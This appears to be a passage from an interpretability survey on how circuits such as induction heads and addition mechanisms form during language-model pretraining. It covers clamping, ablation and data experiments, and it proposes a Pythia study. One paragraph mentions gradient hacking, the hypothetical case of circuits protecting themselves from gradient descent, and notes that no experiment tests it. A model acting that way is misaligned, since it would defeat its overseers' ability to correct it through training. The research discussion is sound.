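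Inserting a perfect part into the checkpoints of an ordinary run measures how far the rest of the circuit had got while the imperfect part held it back, whereas clamping measures how fast the rest can learn without that obstacle. In the two-weight model, with u starting at 0.0001, setting b to 1 at each saved checkpoint makes the output equal to a, which passes one half at time 4.1. If b is 1 throughout training, a passes one half at 0.7. In the real network, the checkpoint test showed a sudden change even for copying, which was smooth under the clamp.

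Singh and colleagues also removed parts of the network throughout training. The finished network had eight heads in its second layer, and ablating any one of them lowered accuracy by at most about 1 percentage point. When they trained the network with only one of these heads, it still learned the task, though more slowly, whichever head they kept. The extra heads were therefore unnecessary for the final performance but sped up learning, an effect that ablating the finished network could not have revealed.

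### Suppressing a structure

Clamping supplies a part that the network would otherwise have to learn. Chen and colleagues did the opposite with their penalty on attention between grammatically related words in BERT:

total loss = loss on the missing words + λ × sum of attention between related words

A positive λ suppresses this attention and a negative one promotes it. The results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs, were:

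| Attention between related words | Loss | Accuracy on grammar | Score on other language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 0.59 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 0.69 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 0.74 |

Permanent suppression lowered grammar accuracy by 7 points. Since guessing gives 50 percent, the model still learned a good deal of grammar some other way. Promoting the structure didn't improve grammar and made the model much worse overall. Chen and colleagues suggest that the structure only has to reach a threshold before the grammatical ability can develop. This might also explain why, across ordinary runs, models with more of the structure were no better at the task.

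Besides removing a structure, the penalty discouraged heads from attending to some of the most informative words in the sentence, and the overall loss rose. The model may need heads that specialise in grammar, or it may need the information in those words. Penalising attention to equally informative but grammatically unrelated words would help to separate these explanations.

The timing of the intervention mattered as much as its direction. Under suppression, the loss dropped early, at around step 6,000, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a competing strategy. When they lifted the penalty well before this drop, grammatical attention appeared sooner and more strongly than in an untreated model. When they lifted it afterwards, grammatical attention never showed its usual spike, but performance suffered only limited damage. Lifting it during the drop produced the worst models on every measure.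 A researcher who tried only one of these schedules could easily draw the wrong conclusion about whether grammatical attention helps.

### Heads that build on earlier heads

A circuit with many parts should be much harder to learn than one with two. If the product model has n equal weights that each start at 0.01, the product reaches one half after 4.6 time units with two weights, about 99 with three, and about 5,000 with four. Training could avoid this delay if some of the parts were useful before the rest existed.

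Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, tested this with chains of references such as "a = 3. b = a. c = b. c = ?", where the answer requires looking up c, then b, then a. The network had to output every item along the chain in one version of the task and only the last item in the other. Muşat trained 64 networks on each version, with one to eight layers, for 10,000 steps.

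All 64 networks trained on the last item alone failed, even though their chains had only three steps. The networks trained on every item had five-step chains and always learned the items in order. Deeper networks got further along the chain.

To see how the parts formed, Muşat followed a 24-layer network with one head per layer as it learned chains of four steps. The network made little progress for about 450 passes through the data. Then an induction circuit appeared in layers 14 and 21 and solved the first step. A head in layer 22 soon reused that circuit for the second step. Heads in layers 23 and 24 then reused the earlier ones for the third and fourth.

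The 64 failures are good evidence that training on the intermediate items made the circuit learnable, at least within 10,000 steps. There is less evidence that each head needed the one before it, because Muşat removed all the intermediate items at once, and the order in which the heads formed was observed in only one network. Leaving out only the second item, or ablating the head in layer 22 throughout training, would test one link at a time.

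### Changing the data to change the circuit

Many tasks have more than one solution, and the training data can determine which one a network learns. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences, each generated by one of K Markov chains, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. The network could predict the next state by checking what had followed the current state earlier in the sequence, which requires an induction head and works for any chain. It could also memorise the K chains, recognise which one had produced the sequence, and use that chain's stored probabilities.

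| Number of chains in training | What the network does |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Memorises the chains and never forms the induction head |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Forms the induction head, then switches to memorising |
| Above about 7,000 | Keeps the induction head |

The upper boundary is extrapolated from how much longer the switch takes as K grows, and a second method put it at about 5,000. Gibson and colleagues attribute the boundary mainly to the network's limited capacity to store and retrieve so many chains.

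They explain the lower boundary as a race. More chains make memorising slower, while the induction head takes about the same time to form whatever the number. Suppose the network mixes the predictions of two circuits:

prediction = g × prediction of circuit A + (1 − g) × prediction of circuit B

Training raises g if A gives the correct next state a higher probability than B does. Training also scales A's updates by g and B's by 1 − g. Once g reaches 0.9, B's updates are scaled by only 0.1, so A's early lead can decide the outcome even if B would eventually have been better.

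To test this, Gibson and colleagues slowed the formation of the induction head by reducing the updates to one of its components. The lower boundary roughly doubled, and capacity can't explain that shift because the data and the network's computation at each step stayed the same. They also sped up memorising by identifying for the network which chain each sequence came from, and the boundary rose about tenfold. This result is harder to interpret because the extra information made memorising easier as well as faster.

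Close to the boundary, the outcome also depended on chance. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on the same 94 chains, changing only the random seed. Some formed the induction head early, while others had not formed it after 50,000 iterations. With only one run per dataset, a researcher could therefore overestimate the effect of a small change in the data or miss it.

Another of their experiments shows that part of a circuit may begin to grow for a reason unrelated to its eventual function. In these data, the next state is slightly more likely than usual to match the one before the current state. Attending to the previous state therefore helps a little even before any head can use it for matching. Gibson and colleagues removed this correlation by redrawing the second-to-last state of each sequence. In a simplified transformer, attention to the previous state then grew with the square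 of time instead of in proportion to it. Their theory had predicted this, because the attention could now grow only as the matching part grew. The finished induction head doesn't use the correlation, so nobody could have identified the correlation's role by studying the finished circuit.

Kinds of variety other than the number of tasks can also matter. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) analyses the first few training steps theoretically and finds that the diversity of distances between repeated trigger tokens influences whether the network learns an induction head or a shortcut that fails on new inputs.

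New data can also strengthen a circuit that already exists. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how Llama-7B keeps track of objects, as in "The apple is in box F", followed later by "Box F contains the". Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic were 82 percent accurate on this task, compared with 66 percent for the original model. A version fine-tuned on conversations reached only 67 percent, so further training alone does not explain the improvement.

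The original model's circuit had 72 attention heads. Those heads alone reached 72 to 73 percent accuracy in the two arithmetic models, while random sets of heads had almost zero accuracy. The full circuits in those models had 175 heads and included nearly all of the original ones. Fine-tuning had therefore improved the existing circuit and added to it. The result also shows that the data that changes a circuit doesn't have to resemble the task the circuit performs.

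### Tracing a circuit back to training examples

Changing a whole dataset shows that something in it matters, but not which examples do. One way to estimate the effect of a single example is to compare two gradients. Let m be a measure of the circuit, such as how strongly a head attends to the right token, and let η be the learning rate. For one small step of ordinary gradient descent,

change in m ≈ −η × (gradient of m · gradient of the loss on the example)

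If the dot product is −20 and η is 0.001, training on the example raises m by about 0.02. A researcher can rank the examples in any of Pythia's batches this way.

The ranking describes only one step from one checkpoint. An example that strengthened a previous-token head at step 500 may have helped make an induction head possible at step 1,500, long after the example's direct effect had ended. Modern optimizers also combine each gradient with earlier ones, so the formula isn't exact even for one step. Researchers therefore need to test the ranking by retraining the model without the top-ranked examples. They can compare the result with one run that leaves out the same number of random examples and another that leaves out the same number of other examples on the same subject.

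Goodfire wants to use interpretability to shape what a model learns from each example, an approach it calls intentional design. It argues that many attempts to use interpretability during training fail because they work against gradient descent. Chen and colleagues' permanent penalty did this and damaged the model, but their brief penalty helped, so opposing gradient descent for a while is not always harmful. Goodfire's argument comes from an essay about its plans, not from an experiment.

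### Are circuits units that training selects?

The results on competition suggest an analogy with natural selection, in which circuits are the units that survive or disappear. Part of the analogy has a mathematical basis, because the product in the two-weight model grows at a rate proportional to its size, like a small population with plenty of food. If two such products start at 0.0001 and add up to the output, with one counting twice as much as the other, the favoured one supplies more than 99 percent of the output by the time the output is correct. The other product remains, because once the error is gone, it shrinks only if training also shrinks the weights.

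The heads that Singh and colleagues studied only partly fit the analogy. The head that learned fastest when trained alone also became the strongest when all eight trained together, as one would expect from a race. But the second strongest head in the full network was among the slowest to learn when trained alone. The presence of the strongest head may have helped it. The heads also relied on the same previous-token heads in the first layer, so they were not separate competitors.

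In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, a LessWrong essay from November, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) no longer thinks that this analogy mainly needs refinement. The author had thought of circuits as units of selection that might even act to protect themselves from gradient descent, a possibility known as gradient hacking. The essay still treats the selection picture as useful, but argues that it assumes an answer to the hardest question, how to decide where one circuit ends and another begins. The picture's predictions depend heavily on what counts as a circuit and what counts as its environment.

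This is a serious objection, because gradient descent adjusts individual weights regardless of where researchers draw the boundaries between circuits. If two circuits share a head, an update that improves one may damage the other, and it isn't clear which one training has selected. Defenders of the analogy can reply that biologists also disagree about whether selection acts on genes, individuals or groups, and still make successful predictions. But biologists can usually identify what is being copied and passed on, and a circuit in a single training run doesn't reproduce.

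The essay proposes looking first for things that training selects together. One test would be to remove one head throughout training and record which other parts fail to form. Parts that repeatedly appear and disappear together would be good candidates for a unit, even if they don't match the circuit found in the finished model. The essay also distinguishes two pictures of where circuits come from, "prune" and "precipitate". In the ordinary sense of these words, results from small networks give some support to both. The frequencies that Ding and colleagues followed in modular addition were present in the random starting weights, and most of them faded. The later heads in Muşat's study formed only after an earlier circuit existed for them to use.

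None of these experiments tests for gradient hacking. Competition between circuits requires only that their updates depend on one another. The two-weight model has that property, even though nothing in it could protect itself.

### Causal claims about a run that happens only once

To test what makes a circuit form, a researcher can resume a training run from a checkpoint and train several branches. Repeating a full run of several trillion tokens dozens of times would take too much compute just to explain one circuit. For OLMo 3, a branch of 4 billion tokens would take less than 0.1 percent of the full run's compute, and ten such branches would take about 0.7 percent.

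Suppose the claim is that a model started to add late because certain attention heads were slow to fetch the numbers. The researcher would need at least three kinds of branch, each repeated with several data orders:

- one that continues unchanged
- one that clamps those heads so that they attend to the numbers
- one that clamps the same heads to other tokens, to show what the disturbance does by itself

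If accuracy rises much sooner only when the heads attend to the numbers, the claim has good support. A second test is to slow the updates to those heads, which should delay the rise if the claim is true. The researcher should also apply the clamp at the starting checkpoint without further training. If the model can't add at that point but can after more training with the clamp, the right inputs probably helped the rest of the circuit learn.

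The branches have to start before the circuit's parts begin to grow. In Gibson and colleagues' experiments, the parts of the induction head were already growing during the plateau, so a branch that began just before the jump would have been too late to show what started that growth. Predicting the size and direction of each effect in advance would also make the result more convincing, because there are many heads and measures to choose from afterwards in a large model.

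Branches cannot test causes that acted before the checkpoint they start from, such as the random initial weights or the first billion tokens of text. To test those, researchers have to repeat the whole run with smaller models. The results apply to the large model only if the same mechanism forms in both. To check this, researchers have to find the circuit in each model and test it with the same interventions.

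## How addition develops during language-model pretraining

To add two numbers, a language model has to represent them, bring them to the equals sign and combine them there. Researchers have measured when some of these steps emerge during training, but in different models and with different tests, so their order is partly inferred.

### Number representations

GPT-J stores numbers as waves with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) investigated where such waves come from. They studied embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to tokens before any layer processes them. They listed the embeddings of consecutive numbers in order and measured how strongly the list repeats at each period. A peak at some period is called a Fourier spike.

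Every system tested had spikes at 2, 5 and 10. The systems included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, language models with other designs, and word embeddings that predate transformers. A count of how often each number occurs in text has the same spikes, probably because people write round numbers more often than others.

Fu and colleagues then asked whether a linear classifier could read a number's remainder from its embedding. The remainder after division by 10, for example, is the last digit. They scored the classifier with

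κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

where T is the number of possible remainders, so guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100 percent. To compare designs fairly, they trained models with around 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. The tokenizer gave each number from 0 to 999 its own token.

| System | Spikes at 2, 5 and 10 | κ for odd or even | κ for the last digit |
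|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 96% | 85% |
| Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent network | Yes | 95% | 78% |
| LSTM, an older recurrent network | Yes | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Number frequencies, with no model | Yes | Near 0 | Near 0 |

A κ of 85 percent means the classifier got the last digit right about 87 percent of the time. The LSTM had a larger spike at period 10 than the transformer, but the classifier could not read the last digit from the LSTM.

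One of their constructions explains how this can happen. Suppose the embedding of a number is a single value, 5 × (last digit) + B × (the number without its last digit):

| | 36 | 37 | 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B = 0.03 | 30.09 | 35.09 | 30.12 |
| B = 50 | 180 | 185 | 230 |

With B = 0.03, the numbers ending in 6 lie close together, so the last digit is easy to read. With B = 50, the number 36 lies next to 37 and far from 46, and no linear classifier can identify the last digit of more than 10.9 percent of the numbers from 0 to 999. The spike at period 10 has the same height in both cases because the averages for the different last digits differ by the same amount. With B = 50, the variation among numbers with the same last digit hides that difference.

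Neither a Fourier spike nor readable remainders are therefore enough to show that a model has an addition circuit. GPT-2 has a κ of 99.9 percent for the last digit, but GPT-2 Small answered none of the additions correctly in Mueller and colleagues' tests. Fu and colleagues also criticise earlier studies for inferring structure from spikes, including Nanda and colleagues' work on modular addition. The criticism is weaker for that work, because Nanda and colleagues also removed the waves and measured how much worse the model performed.

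### What makes the last digit readable

To find out what in the text produces readable digits, Fu and colleagues trained the transformer again with different kinds of information removed:

| Change during training | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4% |
| The model sees at most eight numbers at once | 77.2% |
| It sees 64 tokens at a time | 72.0% |
| It sees at most two numbers at once | 53.0% |
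| It sees one number at a time | 45.0% |
| It sees two tokens at a time | 40.6% |
| Runs of numbers come from unrelated documents | 28.8% |
| Each number is a random draw with the original frequencies | Near 0 |

The spikes survived every change. Readability depended on several kinds of information, including the words around a number and the other numbers near it.

In the run where the model saw only one number at a time, it could not train on addition because it never saw both numbers of a sum. A classifier could still read the last digit about half the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Part of the number representation can therefore form without any training on addition.

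In the transformer trained on unchanged text, the spikes and the readability of remainders both grew smoothly. This is good evidence against one large jump in the representation, but it doesn't rule out many small ones, because the score averages over 1,000 numbers that might become readable at different times.

This representation may later help a model learn addition. When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models on six-digit and nine-digit sums, the one trained on unchanged text learned much faster than the one trained on text with random numbers. But randomizing the numbers also removed everything else the text could teach about them, so the readable remainders may not explain the difference.

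### When addition itself produces waves

Training on addition can also lead a network to learn remainders, depending on how the tokenizer splits the numbers. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch only on addition. If each token holds three digits, 201738 + 304415 = 506153 becomes two smaller problems. The last tokens give 738 + 415 = 1153, so the network must drop the thousand and output "153". The first tokens give 201 + 304 + 1 = 506. Each output token is a sum modulo 1,000, much like the modular addition in Nanda and colleagues' network. Models trained on sums of numbers with up to nine digits developed readable remainders with both optimizers the researchers tried.

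Remainders stayed unreadable, however, when every number and answer was a single token. The network never had to drop a thousand, so nothing in the task favoured periods of 2, 5 and 10. The results also varied with the optimizer and the random seed. With one optimizer, accuracy on unseen sums jumped late in training for one seed but stayed at chance for the other. The successful network apparently learned to add without readable remainders at these periods.

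Fu and colleagues confirmed the tokenizer's role by training models on six-digit sums with two tokenizers. Remainders became readable when tokens held three digits but not when most numbers were single tokens.

Llama 3 and OLMo 2 represent the answer to a two-digit sum as a single token, so training on these sums alone might not produce the periodic features that researchers find in such models. Those features could instead come from ordinary text or longer sums, and the addition circuit could then use them.

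### Pythia after it has learned arithmetic

Nikankin and colleagues tracked the neurons in their bag of heuristics through the training of Pythia 6.9B, using 13 checkpoints spaced 10,000 steps apart, from step 23,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. At each checkpoint, they sorted the important neurons by rule, such as "the first number is even", and compared them with the neurons of the final model.

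The final set of neurons accumulated gradually. At each checkpoint, some important neurons followed rules that they would later lose, but these mattered less than the neurons shared with the final model, which supplied an average of 79 percent of the rule-following neurons' total contribution to the circuit's performance.

The researchers repeated their ablations at each checkpoint to look for a competing mechanism. As in Llama3-8B, removing neurons whose rules applied to a problem reduced accuracy far more than removing randomly chosen ones. Removing 25 of the matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint. The model already depended on rule-following neurons at step 23,000, so they didn't replace an unrelated method after that.

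Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the mechanism emerges steadily, but their data support this only for the checkpoints they studied, which begin at step 23,000. They started there because it was the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic performance. By then the model had been trained on about 48 billion tokens, 16 percent of the run. They therefore observed a working circuit mature and could not see how it began. If Nanda and colleagues had started after epoch 14,000, they would have missed both the formation of the Fourier circuit and the jump in accuracy.

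The 79 percent figure also averages over addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so the share for addition alone could be quite different. The 60 percent threshold for matching a rule also adds uncertainty, because a neuron that moves from 58 to 62 percent would appear to join the final set although it had hardly changed.

### OLMo 2 before it can add

Li and Subramani had the opposite problem with OLMo 2 1B because most of their checkpoints come from before the model could add. They used eight checkpoints from the main stage of training, which lasted about 4 trillion tokens, and two from the final stage. Accuracy on their prompts, which were two-digit sums such as "Compute: 47 + 63 =", rose from 2 to 37 percent in the final stage.

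The extra maths in that stage's training data could explain the improvement in addition, but the model may also have become better at answering questions in general. In the same stage, its accuracy rose from 27 to 60 percent on easy science questions and from 38 to 98 percent on a multiple-choice task about colours, neither of which involves adding. Comparing the log-probability of the right sum with that of other numbers would help to separate better arithmetic from better handling of the format.

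Accuracy was near zero for most of the run, so ablation had almost no performance to reduce and could show little. A method that ranks a model's parts still returns a list in this case, and the list can look convincing. Li and Subramani measured how much of each prompt's circuit consisted of parts that recurred on at least 95 percent of prompts for the same task. This share was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44 to 67 percent depending on the task. For addition, it was between 7 and 19 percent in the later part of the main stage. The apparent circuit was therefore most consistent when the model couldn't add. Those recurring parts probably did general work that every prompt needed.

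### Where addition comes among other skills

Pythia 6.9B does well at arithmetic after 48 billion tokens, while OLMo 2 1B can hardly add after 4 trillion. Size probably explains part of the difference, but the tests also used different prompts. Token count is therefore a poor guide to when addition appears. The order in which models learn addition and other skills may be more consistent.

In Liu and colleagues' comparison of model families, models learned copying first, then simple changes to words, such as capitalizing them, then grammatical forms, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. They learned multi-step arithmetic late, along with other complex reasoning. Where single additions fall in this order is much less certain, because the basic arithmetic test had only ten questions, which gives a standard error of 16 percentage points at 50 percent accuracy. The checkpoints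 were also about 20 billion tokens apart.

*From Next-Token to Mathematics* (2024) tracked Pythia 12B on problems sorted by American school grade. At step 28,000, the model did best at adding and subtracting within 5, which children learn in kindergarten. By step 57,000, it did equally well on first-grade word problems with numbers up to 20. These scores were still low, at 37 percent on the kindergarten problems. Early in training, the model often repeated the question instead of answering it, so some of its failures may have had little to do with arithmetic.

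Models may learn to add common numbers before rare ones. Biderman and colleagues compared Pythia's accuracy on numbers that are common in its training text with its accuracy on rare ones. For multiplication with four worked examples in the prompt, the gap in Pythia 12B grew from 13 percentage points at step 13,000 to 76 at the end of training. If addition behaves similarly, the step at which it first appears depends on which numbers researchers test.

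Models may also learn the digits of an answer in a particular order. Zhao and colleagues found that a small transformer learned the highest digit first, as did Pythia 1B when they fine-tuned it to add four numbers. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identified separate groups of MLP neurons for the units, tens and hundreds in a range of fully trained language models. Measuring each group at earlier checkpoints would show whether the groups form in the same order during ordinary pretraining.

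Training data can change the order in which a model learns these skills. Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026), in *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, trained an 86-million-parameter model on problems with every step written out. It first learned to follow the procedure and only later to retrieve intermediate results without working through the steps. Ordinary web text contains far fewer worked problems, so this result shows that the order is possible but is little evidence of how common it is.

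### Simpler strategies before the right one

A model that answers incorrectly may still be following a strategy, and that strategy can change before accuracy does. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. At each checkpoint, the researchers fitted a regression that predicted the model's choice from which name had appeared more often in the training text so far, which came first in the prompt, and which was the right answer. They then measured how much worse the prediction became when they left out each factor in turn.

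In models with 163 million parameters, choices first followed frequency, then position, and finally the right answer. The share of text that practised the task controlled what happened next:

| Share of practice sentences | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 or 0.01% | The model stays with position and never learns the task |
| 0.1% | It starts to use the right answer around step 2,500 |
| 1% | It does so within the first 1,000 steps and skips the position stage |

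When Chan and colleagues evened out how often each country appeared in the natural text, the frequency stage became much weaker, so word frequency was a cause of it. They found the same order of stages in OLMo 2 models, although some stages were missing for some tasks and model sizes. The regression describes the model's choices, not the circuits behind them, but researchers can use it to decide where to look for those circuits.

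Early in training, a model might answer addition questions with a common number or by repeating one of the numbers in the question. Nikankin and colleagues' earliest checkpoint comes too late to show whether this happens.

### Was there a phase change?

In small transformers, the answer depends on the measure, and the same is true here:

| Model | Measure | What happened | Limits of the evidence |
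|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition network | Accuracy on unseen sums | Jumped after about 10,000 epochs | None from spacing, since researchers can save any step |
| Modular addition network | Excluded loss | Rose over 8,000 epochs before the jump | Requires knowing that the network uses waves |
| 300-million-parameter transformer | Readable remainders | Grew smoothly | The model was too small to test on general mathematics |
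| Pythia 6.9B | Neurons shared with the final circuit | Accumulated gradually | Starts after accuracy has risen |
| OLMo 2 1B | Accuracy on two-digit sums | Rose from 2 to 37% in the final stage | The data changed at the same time |

No result in the table shows a phase change in a language model's addition circuit. OLMo 2's accuracy rises steeply, but nobody has measured how its circuit changed during that rise. The results that show gradual change concern either how models represent numbers or a circuit that already worked. A sudden change could have occurred in Pythia before step 23,000.

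A language model may also learn addition differently from the modular network, because it usually sees new text instead of the small, repeated set of examples that grokking requires. But a few sums, such as 2 + 2 = 4, occur so often in ordinary text that a model could memorise them before it learned a general method. Average accuracy over all sums could then rise smoothly even if the model learned the general method suddenly.

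### An experiment on the onset

Pythia 6.9B is the best public model for studying how addition develops during pretraining. It learns to add early, its data don't change during the run, its exact training text is known, and it has 34 public checkpoints up to step 23,000. Including Nikankin and colleagues' 12 later checkpoints would connect the onset of addition with the circuit they described.

The basic prompt set is every sum of two numbers below 100 whose numbers and answer are single tokens in Pythia's vocabulary. Each sum appears in two fixed formats, such as "36 + 59 =" and a short sentence. It is best to leave out worked examples, because induction heads could use them to improve the model's accuracy. The researcher also counts how often each number and each complete sum has appeared in the training text before each checkpoint.

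**Behaviour.** The main score is the log-probability of the right answer relative to all numbers from 0 to 198, with separate scores for the last digit and the rough size. A regression like Chan and colleagues' can then look for early strategies. For each possible answer c, it calculates

score(c) = w₁ × log(1 + count of c) + w₂ × [c repeats a number in the prompt] + w₃ × [c is within 5 of the sum] + w₄ × [c has the right last digit] + w₅ × [c is the sum]

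A bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For 36 + 59, a tendency to answer 59 raises w₂, to answer 93 raises w₃, and to answer 85 raises w₄. If the model gets sums right while w₅ stays near zero, its behaviour is consistent with two separate paths, one for size and one for the last digit.

**Parts of the circuit.** The researcher measures three parts separately at every checkpoint:

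1. For the representation, replace a number's activation with the wave pattern fitted to that checkpoint, and compare the effect with that of a pattern fitted to scrambled numbers.
2. For the attention heads, take those that fetch the numbers at step 23,000 and force them to attend to the numbers at earlier checkpoints. Forcing them to attend to other tokens is the control.
3. For the neurons, rank them separately on two halves of the prompts, make operand plots of the ones near the top of both lists, and remove them.

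If forcing the heads makes an early checkpoint add, the part that combines the numbers formed before the routing did. If the checkpoint still doesn't add, the result is harder to interpret, because the later layers may not yet be able to use these heads' output.

To test whether the model adds last digits with a lookup table or a rotation, the researcher groups the sums by their ordered pair of last digits, such as 6 and 9. There are 100 pairs, and each covers about 100 sums. The researcher fits an S-curve to the improvement on each pair and compares the midpoints, which should be more spread out for a lookup table. Random groups of about 100 sums show how much the midpoints vary by chance. Pairs that contain common numbers might improve early in either case, so the comparison should adjust for how often each number has appeared.

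**New runs.** The public checkpoints come from one run. The other Pythia sizes aren't independent repeats, because they were trained on the same text in the same order. PolyPythias has extra runs, but only of models with at most 410 million parameters, which are too small to add well. Independent repeats would therefore require new runs, but only over the first 48 billion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, each run would take about 2 × 10²¹ operations, or around 1,400 hours on one H100 at 40 percent of its peak speed. That is less than the estimated 3,800 hours for training transcoders on a single checkpoint of a 9-billion-parameter model.

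Three new training runs with different seeds could save a checkpoint every 100 steps around the onset of addition. Three more could use the same seeds but replace written-out sums in the training text with other text of the same length. All six should keep the original learning-rate schedule, which was designed for 143,000 steps, so that they can be compared with Pythia.

**Attribution graphs** are more practical for OLMo 2 1B, whose accuracy rises within a short final stage. Hanna and Ameisen needed only seconds per graph for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion. Training the transcoders takes much longer. Two transcoders for each of six checkpoints, at up to 210 hours per transcoder, would take up to 2,520 hours. Drawing graphs for the same 200 sums with all 12 transcoders would add 40 hours even at a minute per graph.

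Some evidence suggests that learned features would work well for addition. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani found that features shared by at least half of the prompts made up 41 percent of a typical sum's circuit, compared with 4 percent for neurons. Of their six tasks, only addition showed such a large difference. Training branches that continue with the old data, with and without a falling learning rate, would show whether the new data caused the features that appear.

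The accounts predict different results:

| Account | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Lookup table | Pairs of last digits improve at different times, and removing the neurons for one pair mainly harms that pair |
| Rotation | Pairs improve together, and moving a number partway to the next one on its circle moves the answer correspondingly |
| Bag of heuristics | Neurons for different rules start to matter at different times, each mainly for the sums its rule covers |
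| Memorised sums first | Sums that appear in the text improve well before equally common numbers in new combinations |
| Late routing | Forcing attention to the numbers makes an earlier checkpoint add |
| Sudden onset | The rise takes a few hundred steps in every run, and a measure of the circuit changes with it |

Several of these could be true of one model. It could memorise common sums, then learn a general method that uses waves for the last digit and simple rules for the size of the answer. In that case, the accuracy gap between familiar and new sums should widen at first and then narrow, even if average accuracy rises smoothly.
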